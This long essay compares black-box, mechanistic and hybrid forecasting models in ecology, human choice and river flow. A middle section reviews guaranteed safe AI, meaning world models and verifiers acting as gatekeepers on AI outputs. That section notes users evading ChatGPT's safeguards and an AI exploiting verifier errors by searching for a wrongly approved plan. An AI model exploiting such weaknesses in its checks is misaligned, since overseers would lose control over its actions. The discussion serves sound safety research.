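In wildlife forecasting, a prediction of no change can be hard to beat. Harris, Taylor and White (2018), in *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices*, predicted the number of bird species at 1,237 sites across the United States. They trained their models on 22 years of surveys and tested them on the following ten. Three of the models, including one that fitted thousands of small decision trees, used climate, elevation and satellite measurements of vegetation. None of the models consistently beat a baseline that predicted each site's past average for every year.

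All the models, including the baseline, explained more than half of the variation in the number of species. Much of that variation was between sites, which had from 8 to 91 species. The baseline used each site's own history, while the environmental models made the same prediction for any two sites with the same climate, elevation and vegetation. A model can therefore appear to capture what determines the number of bird species and still not help predict how that number will change.

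Simple baselines can also match mechanistic models at forecasting. Since 1995, US officials have used four models of mallard ducks to help set hunting rules, and each year they give more weight to the models that forecast best. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* (Koons, Riecke and colleagues, 2022) compared these models with a null model, which predicts that next year's population will equal this year's. From 1996 to 2019, the null model's typical error was the same as that of the top-weighted model, and its systematic bias was less than a sixth as large. The officials could not have learned this from the weights, which depend only on how the four models perform relative to one another.

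Several of the earlier explanations for small accuracy gaps apply here, since many animal populations change slowly from year to year and wildlife records are often short and noisy. A model that uses the weather also needs a weather forecast, whose errors add to the model's own. Mechanisms can still matter. When Koons and colleagues added the effect of wetlands to the no-change rule, its bias fell further.

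### Adding species and mechanisms

Given enough data, information about other species can improve forecasts. In *Beyond single-species models*, Clark, Ernest and colleagues (2025) used 25 years of monthly captures of nine rodent species in the Arizona desert. Their largest model predicted each species' numbers from temperature, vegetation and the previous month's numbers of all nine species. It was the most accurate model in four of six tests of forecasts up to a year ahead. The simplest model, which used only each species' own past, did worst overall.

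The largest model was slightly worse than a simpler one when its training data ended just before a drought changed the mix of species. Pre-drought relationships between species may have been a poor guide to what came after. All the models that used environmental data had the temperature and vegetation that actually occurred, which a real forecaster would not have. People can plot the model's curves and inspect its 81 coefficients, but Clark and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as direct effects of one species on another. Two species may rise and fall together because both respond to something the model leaves out.

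A changing environment does not always make ecosystems harder to forecast. For *Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts*, Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues (2025) kept 30 bottles of algae and other microbes for 41 weeks, half in constant light and half in gradually dimming light. They used five methods, including empirical dynamic modelling, random forests and neural networks, to forecast the last 12 of 123 time points, one 2.3-day step at a time. One version of empirical dynamic modelling had an error of about 0.69 in constant light and 0.59 in dimming light, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. This difference could be due to chance.

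Dimming made forecasts more accurate in the bottles with more species. Limberger and colleagues suggest that it caused some species to decline steadily, which made each measurement a better predictor of the next. But the light had stopped dimming about two months before the test period began, so the training data already included the new conditions. The methods also predicted variation around a trend rather than the trend itself. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about forecasting under entirely new conditions.

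Catford and colleagues' grassland study gives stronger support to mechanistic models. They predicted the weight of five grasses six years after sowing, in mixtures of two to five species on soils with different amounts of nitrogen. The model combined four mechanisms: competition for nitrogen, the spread of seeds, differences in where and when the grasses grow, and rates of growth and death. Its parameters came from separate measurements and from grasses grown alone, and the researchers did not adjust them to fit the mixtures. The model accounted for 65% of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.65).

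The researchers then tested all 2,048 combinations of 11 model features, switching each one on or off. Versions with one or two mechanisms predicted much less accurately, while versions with three did nearly as well as the full model. The researchers had not tuned the parameters to the mixtures, so extra features could not improve the score just by making the model more flexible. However many mechanisms it included, the model predicted Kentucky bluegrass poorly. This species often fails when sown alone, so the researchers could not measure its traits accurately. As in the simulated populations, a reasonable mechanism helped little without good parameter values.

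Once a version had three mechanisms, it mattered little which three they were, so forecasters can use whichever traits are easiest to measure. For the same reason, accurate forecasts do not show which mechanisms matter most, and Catford and colleagues suggest that ecologists may have been too quick to name a single dominant process in other grasslands. The study did not include a black-box model, so it does not show how much, if at all, using readable equations reduced accuracy.

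### Predicting the effects of a quota or a warmer climate

Managers need models that include mechanisms because they have to compare actions. The no-change rule for mallards predicts the same population whether hunters shoot no ducks or half of them. The officials' models account for hunting, but they differ in how it affects natural deaths. Suppose 30 of every 100 ducks would die of natural causes in a year without hunting, and hunters shoot 10. If the natural death rate stays the same, 30% of the remaining 90 also die, and 63 survive. If natural deaths fall enough to offset the hunting, 70 survive.

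Past forecasts may not show which of these is right. By 2019, the officials had given 72% of the weight to a model in which hunting adds to natural deaths. But hunting rates have tended to rise and fall with the density of ducks, and none of the four models includes an effect of crowding on natural survival. Koons and colleagues warn that the apparent effect of hunting may partly be an effect of crowding. *Informing policy via dynamic models*, a study of cholera in Haiti, extends the Lucas critique from economics to models of disease.

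Managing an ecosystem with a model can even produce evidence that favours the model. In one of Boettiger's simulated fisheries, the better forecasting model gave the worse quotas, but the manager would have had little reason to suspect a problem because both the stock and the catch kept matching the model's predictions.

A warmer climate raises a similar problem, because it may create conditions with no precedent in the record. Empirical dynamic modelling would then have no close matches to use. A mechanistic model can still make a prediction if someone has measured how growth and survival depend on temperature, but the prediction will be wrong if warming also brings in a disease or predator that the model leaves out.

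The most direct way to test such predictions is to intervene. In *Transitions in population dynamics*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1997) used a mechanistic model of flour beetles to predict which adult death rates would produce steady numbers, regular cycles or irregular fluctuations, then imposed those rates on laboratory beetles to see whether the populations changed as predicted. Managers of wild populations have less freedom to experiment, but Koons and colleagues describe a form of management in which managers deliberately depart for a time from the policy that looks best. They might change a population's size enough to see how crowding affects it, and accept a worse harvest in the meantime.

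## The case for learning a world model instead of building it by hand

Ecologists can test a prediction by changing a population slightly and watching the result, but trying out a powerful AI system's plan is a poor way to find out whether it is dangerous. Testing the system before release can also miss serious faults. Dalrymple and colleagues note that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They would prefer an approach closer to structural engineering, where better theory made bridges much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They propose guaranteed safe AI, which means working out what an AI system's actions would do before allowing it to take them.

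### Proofs about a model

Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to prove that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier checks its output, not the reasoning behind it. But people have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable if possible.

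Suppose an AI system sets quotas for the fishery, and the specification requires the stock to stay above 2 for the next 20 years. The stock is now 5, and the AI proposes a catch of 0.9 every year. In the logistic model with $r = 0.4$ and $K = 10$, a stock of 5 grows by 1 in a year, so it rises despite the catch and eventually levels off near 6.6. The verifier can prove that the stock stays above 2 in this model, so the plan passes. But if the real growth rate is 0.3, the fish never add more than 0.75 a year, which is less than the catch. The stock shrinks from the first year and falls below 2 in the fifteenth, even though the proof is valid, because the model it relies on has the wrong growth rate.

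A specification that covers only the AI's outputs avoids this weakness. A verifier could prove, without any model of fish, that the AI never proposes a catch above 0.9. But that proof would not show whether the fish survive, which is what the manager wants to know.

### Six levels of world model

The safety ranking of world models by Dalrymple and colleagues runs from level 0 to level 5. The fishery examples below are illustrations.

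| Level | World model | In the fishery | What people must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the AI's training | An AI trained on past quotas | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The fifty-neuron network | Nothing, though they can test its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | A program that proposes many growth equations and says how probable each is | Enough to compare its output with known theories |
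| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Growth equations that biologists have checked term by term | Every part |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics | A growth equation derived from the physics of fish and water | The physics and what the model's terms refer to |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A fixed cap on the proposed catch | The specification |

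Interpretability is needed most at level 3. At level 4, a computer can check the steps between the physics and the model, so people have less to read. Level 5 gives the most certainty, but only about claims that do not depend on how the world works.

The level 2 test checks whether the learned system gives enough probability to models that scientists have already proposed. It would catch a system that missed the logistic equation altogether, but not one that gave the equation a reasonable probability and spread the rest over nonsensical models. It is also of little use where the scientists' own models are poor.

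Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at level 4 or 5. By their own definitions, though, the logistic equation seems to belong at level 3, since biologists can audit it but nobody has derived it from physics. They allow a single AI system to combine models from different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A guarantee about those people would still depend on the weaker model.

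### From aircraft to economies

The argument for learning a world model starts from settings where engineers already write one by hand. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, these include controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where engineers know or can control the conditions of use. The resulting guarantees are still narrower than they may sound. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked part of the landing computer's design against every permitted input, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. A proof about a car's controller likewise depends on assumptions about traffic, which may stop being true if people drive more aggressively once they are used to self-driving cars.

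Dalrymple and colleagues then argue that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems entirely by hand. Hand-built models of these systems often predict poorly, but some learned models have done no better than simple baselines, as the bird surveys showed. The failure of hand-built models is therefore weak evidence that learned ones will succeed.

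How accurate a model must be also depends on the specification. If $K$ is 10, a manager can show that a yearly catch of 0.5 will not push the stock below 5 by knowing only that the growth rate $r$ is between 0.2 and 1. A rough hand-built model can therefore support a guarantee if the manager accepts a smaller catch. The same approach might work for some questions about an economy, such as whether a bank could survive a given loss, but it helps less when a plan's safety depends on how millions of people respond.

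Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if people cannot write the model, a machine must learn or generate it. A language model could write it as a program, or an algorithm could infer a range of probable theories from data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many learning methods give confident but wrong predictions in new situations. In economies, people also change their behavior when policy changes (the Lucas critique), so records from a single policy may not be enough to predict the effects of another. The complexity of a system is a good reason to learn the parts that nobody can write, but it does not show that a machine should, or could, learn the whole model.

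A learned model can also lack the information a safety engineer most needs. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An engineer wants to know how worse visibility or a degraded sensor would affect a particular car's safety, which is a question about causes. The engineer also needs to know the conditions in which the model stops applying, and learned models seldom come with this information.

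An audit could in principle fill these gaps, but an automatic one may miss them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested 135 game models written by language models. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. Many of the rest included structure that the game did not have, such as an extra level of bidding. A verifier using such a model would assess safety in the wrong game, and planning correctly within that game would not help.

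### A readable model of a person

A model that could predict a chess grandmaster's move in any position would have to play about as well as the grandmaster. Similarly, a model that could predict everything a person might do would need all of that person's abilities. This seems to be why Dalrymple and colleagues say that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and why they doubt that anyone can build such a model.

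The argument does not show that a learned world model must be unreadable. Nobody has proved that general intelligence has to be opaque, and Legg's theorem about universal predictors does not prove it either. In practice, however, the AI systems with the most general abilities are large neural networks, which are hard to interpret, and Centaur is an adapted version of one.

Still, a world model seldom has to predict everything about a person. Prospect theory needs only three parameters to predict how people value simple lotteries. A traffic planner needs to know how many drivers will take the motorway, not what each of them is thinking. Prediction is harder when an AI system talks to people, because its plan may depend on how one official reacts to an argument that nobody has made before. If no system short of an AGI could predict that reaction, people would have to trust one AGI to check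 another.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping the model readable by listing the ways a person might behave, without saying how likely each is, and having the verifier check them all. This makes the model less precise and probably makes the AI more cautious.

### Whether any model could be accurate enough

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic for any model, hand-built or learned, to be accurate enough. They say a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. For example, if biologists know only that $r$ is between 0.3 and 0.5, the verifier would reject a yearly catch of 0.9 from a stock of 5 but accept one of 0.7.

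They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan is safe for $n$ steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then

$$P(\text{the plan is safe in reality}) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the guarantee is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A system that acts once a minute takes 1,000 steps in under 17 hours.

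| Steps | Guarantee, ε = 0.001 | Guarantee, ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (yearly for 20 years) | 98% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 8,760 (hourly for a year) | 0.02% | 92% |

With a guarantee of 37%, the chance of harm can be lower than 63%, because many errors in a model don't affect safety. Errors may also occur together. For example, a growth rate that is wrong in one year is wrong in every year. If errors cluster in this way, the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without one could be as high as 99.9%.

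In another respect, the formula overstates reliability, because it assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most $\varepsilon$ whatever happened before. If we know only that each step, considered separately, has at most a 0.1% chance of error, then every possible future could contain an error, each at a different step. The guaranteed chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is then only $1 - 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 0$.

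Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for an economy in which AI systems are acting, and an estimate from past data may be too low. Suppose that out of every 1,000 plans it considers, the world model wrongly approves one that is dangerous. A random choice would have a 0.1% chance of picking that plan, but an AI system that searches all 1,000 for the most profitable may well choose it, if the model's error makes the plan look profitable.

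*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic about measuring a learned model's errors. It proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a symbolic summary of it for a verifier to analyse. It also cites methods that can measure the error of such summaries. These methods could replace a guess at $\varepsilon$ with a measurement, though presumably only for conditions like those the agent learned in.

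Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to sceptics that if AI is powerful enough to be seriously dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably, which they argue it could do only in a fairly predictable world.

The reply has some merit, but a reliable plan does not require a complete model. A driver can reach a distant city by reacting to traffic along the way, without predicting it. A dangerous AI could likewise adjust its plan as events unfolded. It would need only one plan that worked, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. Even if the AI had an accurate world model, that model might be in a form nobody could read. An AI could also do serious damage by accident in a world that neither it nor anyone else could predict.

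Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. If no model is good enough to show that an AI meets a specification, presumably nothing can ensure that it does. This is persuasive about guarantees, but people can reduce a risk without guaranteeing safety, for instance by limiting what an AI can do and stopping it when something looks wrong. These measures also depend on assumptions, but they don't require a forecast of each action's effects on the whole economy.

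### The critics

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that guaranteed safe AI has only moved the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, but would rather put the effort into asking directly which threats are worrying and why each might or might not occur.

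Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors. They want machines that manufacture DNA to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

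Knowing the laws of physics would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be learned from physics alone. Collecting such facts in full detail is a huge task, since a map of just one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes.

These figures are a strong objection to level 4 but a weaker one to level 3. Toxicologists learned that cyanide is poisonous without simulating a body atom by atom, and an audited model can use their findings. But its predictions about new, untested molecules, which are the ones people worry about, cannot be as certain.

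Social harms are hard to specify as well as to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a rule against false content would not prevent all misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" has disputed borderline cases and suggest using simpler substitutes where possible. A proof would then cover only the substitute, which may differ from harm in the cases that matter.

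Some researchers who do not oppose the idea are also cautious. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or how it carries out a plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave, but still lists verifiable models of AI's effects on its surroundings as a research direction.

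### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

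The programme had intended to pay for a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need, but in late 2025 ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to develop.

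ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity its main focus. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can download and run without one. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the near future.

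Proofs are more promising for software than for society, because the code supplies much of the world model. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change is not evidence that modelling economies or ecosystems had failed. But the programme no longer concentrates on the hardest part of the original argument. Some related work continues. ARIA describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theorists designing languages in which people,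 and later AI systems, could write world models and specifications.

Ammann expects AI to do more of the proving, which would leave people to audit the specifications and assumptions. They would also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to their system. Ammann names ecological and macroeconomic modelling as a later frontier, where the aim may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent. Showing consistency could help find contradictions between the parts of a large model. It would not determine the fishery's quota, because growth rates of 0.3 and 0.4 are both consistent with the logistic equation, but a yearly catch of 0.9 is safe only at the higher rate.

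## Hybrid models: learned parts inside a theory's structure

The fishery manager may have the wrong growth rate, but the logistic curve may also be the wrong shape. A hybrid model leaves the shape open and keeps the rest of the equation:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + g(s_t) - h_t$$

Here $g$ is a small neural network that takes the stock and returns the year's growth. The model keeps the theory's assumptions that growth depends only on the stock and that each tonne caught leaves one tonne fewer in the water. To fit the model, a computer predicts each year's stock from the previous year's, calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps many times. The modeller then feeds the network every stock from 0 to 10 and plots the growth it returns. A parabola would support the logistic equation, and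 a curve that falls below zero at low stocks would count against it.

Peterson and colleagues' neural prospect theory and Mi and colleagues' model of the US economy are both hybrids of this kind. Hybrids written in continuous time, such as $dS/dt = g(S) - h$, belong to a family called universal differential equations. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, include the river models discussed below in this family.

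### Finding the fault in a theory of learning

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used hybrids to find out what was wrong with the standard theory of learning from rewards, in which people keep a running estimate of each option's value. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options that each paid between 1 and 100 points. The payoffs drifted over a block of 150 choices, so people had to keep learning. The researchers fitted their models to data from 690 participants, used another 86 to pick settings such as network size, and tested the models on the remaining 86.

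The best hand-built model, chosen from 48 variants, has six parameters. It moves the value of the chosen option towards the latest reward, lets values fade back to a starting level, and adds a bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice. Eckstein and colleagues then loosened this model in steps:

| Model | What determines the chosen option's new value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-built model | A fixed formula using its old value and the reward | 60.6% |
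| Same structure, free equations | Any function of its old value and the reward | 60.8% |
| With context | Also the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| With separate memory | Any function of the reward and a memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | No built-in structure | 68.3% |

The scores are the typical probability that a model gave to the option the person chose, although the paper describes them as the percentage of choices predicted correctly. Guessing would score 25%. Small gaps in score compound over a block, so at these rates the unrestricted network would give a person's whole sequence of 150 choices a probability about 60 million times higher than the hand-built model would.

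Replacing the equations with networks raised the score by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The reward network could have learned any rule for combining the old value with the reward, such as one that gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, but it learned almost the same linear formula that psychologists already used. That formula was therefore close to the best rule for combining those two inputs, and the missing 7.5 points had to come from information that the structure left out.

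This reasoning assumes that training found roughly the best rule available, which is plausible because the same training method reached 68.3% with a looser structure. The equation for fading values also stayed fixed throughout, but it cannot explain the lower score, because the hybrid with separate memory used the same equation and still matched the unrestricted network.

Part of the missing information was context. A reward of 50 points means something different when the other options seem worth 10 than when they seem worth 90. The rest came from memory. In the standard theory, an option's value both summarises past rewards and drives the next choice. The most accurate hybrid separates these functions. It stores the history of rewards in a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from one step to the next, and uses the values only to drive choices. A second network does the same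 for the history of actions.

### What the fitted memory does

The memory model converts each reward directly into a value along an S-shaped curve, instead of updating an old value. The main component of the memory controls how steep the curve is. The steeper the curve, the more a slightly better reward raises the chance that people choose the same option again. The steepness rises a little after large rewards and falls a little after small ones. It also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times. Other components of the memory follow the last few rewards or the whole block.

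Eckstein and colleagues also had the models play the game by themselves, the kind of test Centaur had trouble with. Suppose one option pays 40 points and then 60, while another pays 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the standard theory values the first at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so it favours the option whose rewards are falling. People favoured rising rewards, and so did the models with context or memory. People also made the same choice for an average of 6.9 rounds in a row. The memory model averaged 7.5, the context model 5.5 and the free-equation version of the standard theory 4.5.

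The memory model is only partly interpretable by the definition used here. A reader can see from its wiring that rewards and habits affect choices separately, and that the same rule applies to all four options. The S-shaped curve is also easy to plot. But the memory is still a small black box. The reward part alone contains more than 1,100 fitted numbers, and its memory has 32 components, which Eckstein and colleagues had to summarise statistically and test with artificial sequences of rewards. A psychologist has to run the model to find out what it predicts after a particular history.

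The psychological conclusion also has limits. A network with memory can pick up a participant's habits during a block, so some of its advantage may come from recognising types of people rather than describing how each person learns. Eckstein and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation but not as part of it. Participants also received a flat hourly rate with no bonus for points. They clearly learned the task, but some regular patterns in their choices might be weaker if their pay depended on their points.

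### Feeding a theory's predictions to a learning algorithm

A hybrid can also leave a theory intact and use its predictions as data. BEAST-GB does this with BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory of how people choose between gambles. BEAST assumes that people doubt the description of the gambles and behave as if they recall what worked in similar situations, as Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*. Prospect theory instead assumes that people believe the stated odds and value each gamble separately.

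BEAST simulates 4,000 people, according to Thomas and colleagues. Each simulated person compares two gambles by adding the difference between their estimated average payouts, the difference between a few imagined outcomes of each, and some random noise. Suppose gamble A pays $3 for certain and gamble B pays $32 with a 10% chance. B pays $3.20 on average, but someone who imagines five outcomes of B has a 59% chance of imagining only zeros. Before noise, the sum is then (3 − 3.20) + (3 − 0) = 2.80 in favor of A, so that person chooses A unless the noise reverses the result. Some of the imagined outcomes are biased, for instance towards the worst case.

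BEAST-GB gives a learning algorithm the description of both gambles, BEAST's prediction, and separate measures of the ideas behind BEAST. The algorithm, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. This design won a competition reported in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019). Entrants had 210 problems for training and predicted choices on 60 new ones. The organisers scored each entry by the number of people whose average choice would predict another person's choice as well as the model did. The winner scored 23.7 and the best entry without machine learning, a variant of BEAST, scored 22.7, a difference that could be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2.

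With so few training problems, the result depended heavily on which theory the algorithm received. Plonsky and colleagues gave several theories in turn to a random forest, using the same score:

| Theory | On its own | As an input to the forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with random errors | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Prospect theory without random errors | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

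The forest improved every theory, but the poor ones remained poor. BEAST did best, even though the comparison should have favoured its rivals. The comparison covered only choices made without feedback, whereas BEAST's main assumptions concern the effects of feedback, and Plonsky and colleagues had fitted the other theories specifically to choices without feedback.

Theory still helped when there was more data. On the large online dataset that Peterson and colleagues collected, BEAST was 66% complete with its original parameters. Refitting raised this to 88%, about the same as their unconstrained network, and BEAST-GB exceeded 92%. Removing BEAST's prediction from BEAST-GB made little difference on this dataset, but removing the measures based on BEAST's ideas still increased the error. The algorithm could learn how to combine the ideas but could not fully discover them from the data.

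In a third dataset, which combines 15 experiments, BEAST was only 36% complete, because it gives average payouts a large weight and many of these participants paid little attention to them. The best version of prospect theory reached 93.8%, and BEAST-GB still did slightly better at 94.8%. BEAST had the percentages wrong but ranked the problems fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its predictions and people's choices. Decision trees can correct the scale of an input, and would do equally well if every prediction were reversed, so that 80% became 20%. They have much more difficulty if the theory makes similar predictions for problems on which people choose differently.

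BEAST-GB also transferred well. After training on 14 of the experiments, it was 85% complete on the fifteenth. For gambles that appeared in several experiments, its predictions had 10% lower error than using people's choices in the other experiments as the prediction. These results are relevant to the problem Thomas and colleagues found, that networks learned the habits of one group of participants.

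The theory makes BEAST-GB easier to explain only where the two models' predictions agree. The winning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's, so Plonsky and colleagues suggest using BEAST to explain them. Where the two disagree, the learning algorithm has changed the prediction through adjustments spread over many trees. Erev and colleagues acknowledge that a complex machine-learning model can win a competition but add little to psychologists' understanding.

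A theory can also be poorly suited to the way a problem is presented. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, replaced the numbers in lotteries with phrases such as "a larger possible gain". After further training on people's choices, the language model GPT-4o had a squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.040 for a model that used features derived from BEAST. With numerical lotteries, BEAST-GB predicted better than GPT-4o.

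### River flow

Hydrologists have tested hybrids on much more data than most ecologists have. Their traditional models treat a river basin as a set of connected stores, or buckets, for snow, soil water and groundwater. In the simplest version, rain $P$ fills a single bucket, evaporation $E$ and the river $Q$ drain it, and a parameter $k$ sets how slowly the water leaves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - Q \qquad\qquad Q = \frac{S}{k}$$

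In a differentiable model, a computer can calculate how each parameter affects the error, so it can train a network to supply the parameters. The network estimates them from the weather and facts about the basin, such as its soil and slope, and the bucket model uses them to calculate the river's flow. Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that such a model could rival purely learned ones at predicting daily flows in US rivers. The usual score is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the flow, so a perfect model scores 1 and a constant forecast of the average flow scores 0.

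The newest comparison is *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* by Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026). Their hybrid had a median score of 0.68 at 2,831 gauges, compared with 0.46 for the US government's National Water Model. On a standard set of smaller basins, the hybrid scored 0.71 and two black-box networks scored 0.72 and 0.73, so the theory did not improve overall accuracy. At low flows, the hybrid's typical bias was 51%, compared with 38% for the better of the two networks. But for floods expected less than once a century, the hybrid's median error in estimating the peak was about a third smaller than that network's 59%.

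A theory could plausibly help with rare floods because the buckets conserve water, so they must store or release even extreme rain, while the networks' internal state can saturate and stop responding. However, Yang and colleagues built the hybrid themselves, and the two networks used different weather data, which may explain part of the gap. A 2025 study, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that hybrids and networks performed similarly in extreme events.

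An average score can hide a missing process. In another test, Yang and colleagues added an equation for rain that falls faster than the ground can absorb it. The overall score barely moved, from 0.706 to 0.710, but errors in flood peaks fell for every size of flood. Someone who judged the equation by the overall score alone might have left it out.

### When the learned part hides a wrong theory

A flexible network can make a wrong theory predict well. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) showed this in *To bucket or not to bucket?* with 669 river basins in Great Britain. They let a network change the parameters of each of three models every day: a standard river model, a single bucket, and a deliberately absurd model in which rain enters the deep groundwater first and rises through the soil before it reaches the river.

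| Theory | Score alone | Score with the network | Hybrid's match with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard river model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A network with no theory scored 0.87. Choosing a theory by its hybrid's accuracy would have favored the single bucket over the standard model. The absurd hybrid outperformed the standard model used on its own in 60% of basins.

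The bucket equation shows how this happens. Suppose the bucket holds 100 millimetres of water. The network can forecast a flow of 2 millimetres today by setting $k$ to 50, and a flow of 10 tomorrow by setting $k$ to about 10. The parameter was supposed to describe how slowly a basin drains, but it now encodes the network's forecast. So an auditor could check every term of the equation and learn almost nothing about why the model predicts a flood.

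Hydrologists often check a hybrid by comparing a quantity it never trained on, such as soil moisture, with an independent estimate. This check offers little protection against a bad model. As the last column of the table shows, the absurd model passed almost as easily as the standard one, because soil moisture closely follows rain and evaporation, which all three models received as inputs.

The theory did constrain the hybrids in one respect, but this constraint made their predictions worse. The buckets cannot create or destroy water, so they cannot correct a rainfall record that is too low. The standard hybrid scored below zero in 44 basins, while the unrestricted network did so in only three. Most of the 44 were also among the worst basins for the standard model on its own, which suggests that the input data were faulty.

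Eckstein and colleagues' free-equation model was much less exposed to this problem. Its reward network received only one old value and one reward, so it could not use the rest of the history to make up for any errors in the theory. The river networks received a year of weather and could have predicted the flow without any buckets. How much we can learn about a theory from a hybrid therefore depends on what information the learned part receives, as well as how flexible it is.

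### Detecting and limiting compensation

If a theory is right, its parameters should vary little from day to day. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measure this variation by calculating the entropy of the parameter values that the network produces, which is higher when the values are more widely spread. For a parameter scaled from 0 to 1, the entropy is 0 if its values spread evenly over the whole range and $\ln(0.01)$, or −4.6, if they spread evenly over a hundredth of it.

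The first test used artificial rivers, whose flows came from a known equation with three parameters. A network connected to the true equation kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their values of 0.8, 1.2 and 24. When the equation was wrong, the hybrid fitted the flows just as well, but the network lowered the drainage parameter during high flows and raised it during low ones. When the true equation had an unnecessary fourth parameter, the network set that parameter to zero and recovered the other three.

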